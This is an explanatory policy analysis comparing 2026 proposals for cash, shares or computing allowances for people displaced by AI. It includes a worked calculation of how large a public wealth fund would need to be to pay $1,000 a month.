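| Plan and date | What a person receives | Where it comes from | What triggers it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
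| Musk's universal high income, 17 April 2026 | Checks of unstated size | Newly created money, by his July account | Unemployment caused by AI, at no stated level | Congress and the Treasury, plus the Fed if it buys the bonds |
| Altman's universal basic compute, May 2024 (before spring) | A slice of an AI model's computing power | Not stated | Nothing stated | Not stated, but probably whoever runs the model |
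| OpenAI's public wealth fund, 6 April 2026 | Possibly a direct share of the fund's returns | Not settled | Nothing stated | Not stated, but probably a public body |
| Yang's reply to Musk, April 2026 | A universal income of unstated size | "AI," by unstated means | Nothing; he wants it "ASAP" | Not stated |
| Amodei's income support, 10 June 2026 | Long-term payments, possibly a basic income | Taxes on relevant companies or capital gains | A large, permanent fall in the demand for labor | The government |
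| Anthropic's capital accounts, June 2026 | An investment account that can hold AI shares | Federal deposits and equity in AI companies | Nothing; they would start now | The account holder, within federal rules |
| Khosla's tax plan, 17 February 2026 (before spring), repeated in March | No federal income tax on people earning under $100,000 | Taxing capital gains like wages and closing tax breaks | The year 2030 | Congress |
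| Anthropic's own fund, 18 October 2026 (after spring) | Possibly direct payments to some groups | 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, or more | Nothing stated | Anthropic |

### Cash, shares and computing power

Someone who loses a job needs money for rent, and each kind of support would provide it differently.

Cash is the simplest option, but Congress would have to renew the funding every year. If Congress stopped paying, recipients would have no asset to sell. A fixed payment would also lose value as prices rise. At the current inflation rate of 3.7 percent, $1,000 would buy about $695 worth of today's goods in ten years. Congress could raise the payment with prices, but it would then need more money each year.

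**A share** can keep paying without a new tax, but its value rises and falls with the profits investors expect. A $300,000 stake in a fund that pays out 4 percent a year provides $1,000 a month. If share prices fell by a third and stayed there, the payment would drop to $667. If the fund instead paid 4 percent of its average value over the past five years, the payment would drop to $933 in the first year and reach $667 only in the fifth.

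Futurism criticizes OpenAI for tying people's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry. That is a real drawback, but shares also provide a kind of insurance that cash doesn't. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a person who loses wages owns something that gains value. OpenAI's plan to invest in ordinary businesses as well as AI companies would also help, since nobody knows which companies will earn the profits.

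AI companies may not capture much of the value AI creates. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba ask whether that value will go to workers, companies, consumers, governments or owners of capital. If fierce competition made AI services almost free, consumers would benefit enormously, but a fund of AI shares would earn very little.

The cash value of a computing allowance depends on the price of computing. Suppose everyone could use 200 hours of computing a month, and an hour sells for $5, as in the earlier lesson-plan example. A person who didn't need any could sell the allowance for $1,000. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same allowance would bring in $200. It would still do as much work as before, but selling it would cover less of the person's rent.

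A fixed number of hours is therefore risky if computing becomes cheap. A fixed percentage of the country's computing power would keep its value better. If total capacity grew tenfold while the price per hour fell by 80 percent, a person's share would double in value. A percentage also fits Restrepo's model, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. Altman spoke of a "slice," which suggests a percentage, but he meant a slice of a single company's model, which could lose its customers to a better one. Chips also wear out, so somebody would have to keep paying for new ones.

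### A fund large enough to pay $1,000 a month

Paying 340 million people $1,000 a month costs $4.08 trillion a year. A fund that can safely pay out 4 percent of its value each year would need to be worth

*$4.08 trillion / 0.04 = $102 trillion*

That is $300,000 for each resident. The entire US stock market was worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026, so even a fund that owned all of it would be too small. Share prices have moved a good deal since then, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

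The fund would need $82 trillion at a payout rate of 5 percent, or $136 trillion at 3 percent, the guideline Norway uses for its oil fund. Paying out more than the fund earns would shrink it over time.

The most ambitious actual proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, is much smaller. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Sanders's Senate office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay everyone a little over $1,000 a year by distributing 5 percent (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). At that valuation, the companies would be worth about $14 trillion in total. The table shows what different holdings would pay at 4 percent.

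| What the fund owns | Value | Monthly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the AI companies covered by Sanders's bill | $0.7 trillion | $7 |
| Half of those companies | $7 trillion | $69 |
| All of those companies | $14 trillion | $137 |
| The whole US stock market | $70 trillion | $686 |
| Enough for $1,000 a month | $102 trillion | $1,000 |

The first row is roughly what OpenAI's idea of a 5 percent stake would produce if every company joined in.

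Altman's 2021 levy would build a fund more gradually. If companies transferred 2.5 percent of their value in shares each year and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22 percent of those companies after ten years. If the levy covered the whole stock market at today's value, that stake would be worth almost $16 trillion and pay about $154 a month.

Economic growth would change these results as much as it changes Musk's. If the economy and share prices both grew elevenfold, the market would be worth $770 trillion. The fund would then need to own only about 13 percent of the market to pay $1,000 a month at today's prices, and the levy would give it that share in six years. A wealth fund can't replace wages today either, but it could start small and grow with the economy.

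The existing funds were easier to set up. Prospect notes that Norway's helps support a generous welfare state and that Alaska's pays each resident around $1,000 a year. Both governments built their funds from oil and mineral income, whereas the shares that an AI fund would hold already have owners. Buying $102 trillion of them would require borrowing about two and a half times the current national debt, and taking them would reduce the savings of ordinary shareholders and pension funds as well as billionaires.

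Congress would also have to earmark the income. The government already owns stock in some private companies, but according to Fortune (2026), no current rule directs the proceeds to people AI has harmed.

### What existed by December 2026

Sanders introduced his plan as a bill in the Senate on 18 June, Fortune (2026) reported. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, as will the bill for a basic income pilot that Bonnie Watson Coleman has introduced in the House. Neither Yang's reply nor Khosla's tax plan appears to have led to legislation, though Khosla has said he hopes a presidential campaign will adopt his plan.

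Congress created Trump Accounts, the one large program already running, in 2025, before any of the spring proposals. They opened on 4 July with $1,000 from the Treasury for babies born from 2025 to 2028, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed putting AI shares into accounts of this kind. The White House may be receptive, since Vice President Vance has said Trump prefers equity to cash payouts.

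Most of the money that the AI companies have committed so far is for research:

- OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 for work on its policy ideas, had received more than 400 responses by 9 June, and was then choosing recipients. The separate OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $250 million to studying AI's economic effects, helping workers through the transition and testing designs such as wealth funds and access to computing.
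- Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $200 million for research and trials of economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

Anthropic's October fund could become the first of these plans to pay people directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, reports that the fund's 5 percent stake could be worth $100 billion or more. Paying out 4 percent of that each year would give every American about $12. The same payout divided among only the 6.9 million people unemployed in November would give each about $580, or less than $50 a month.
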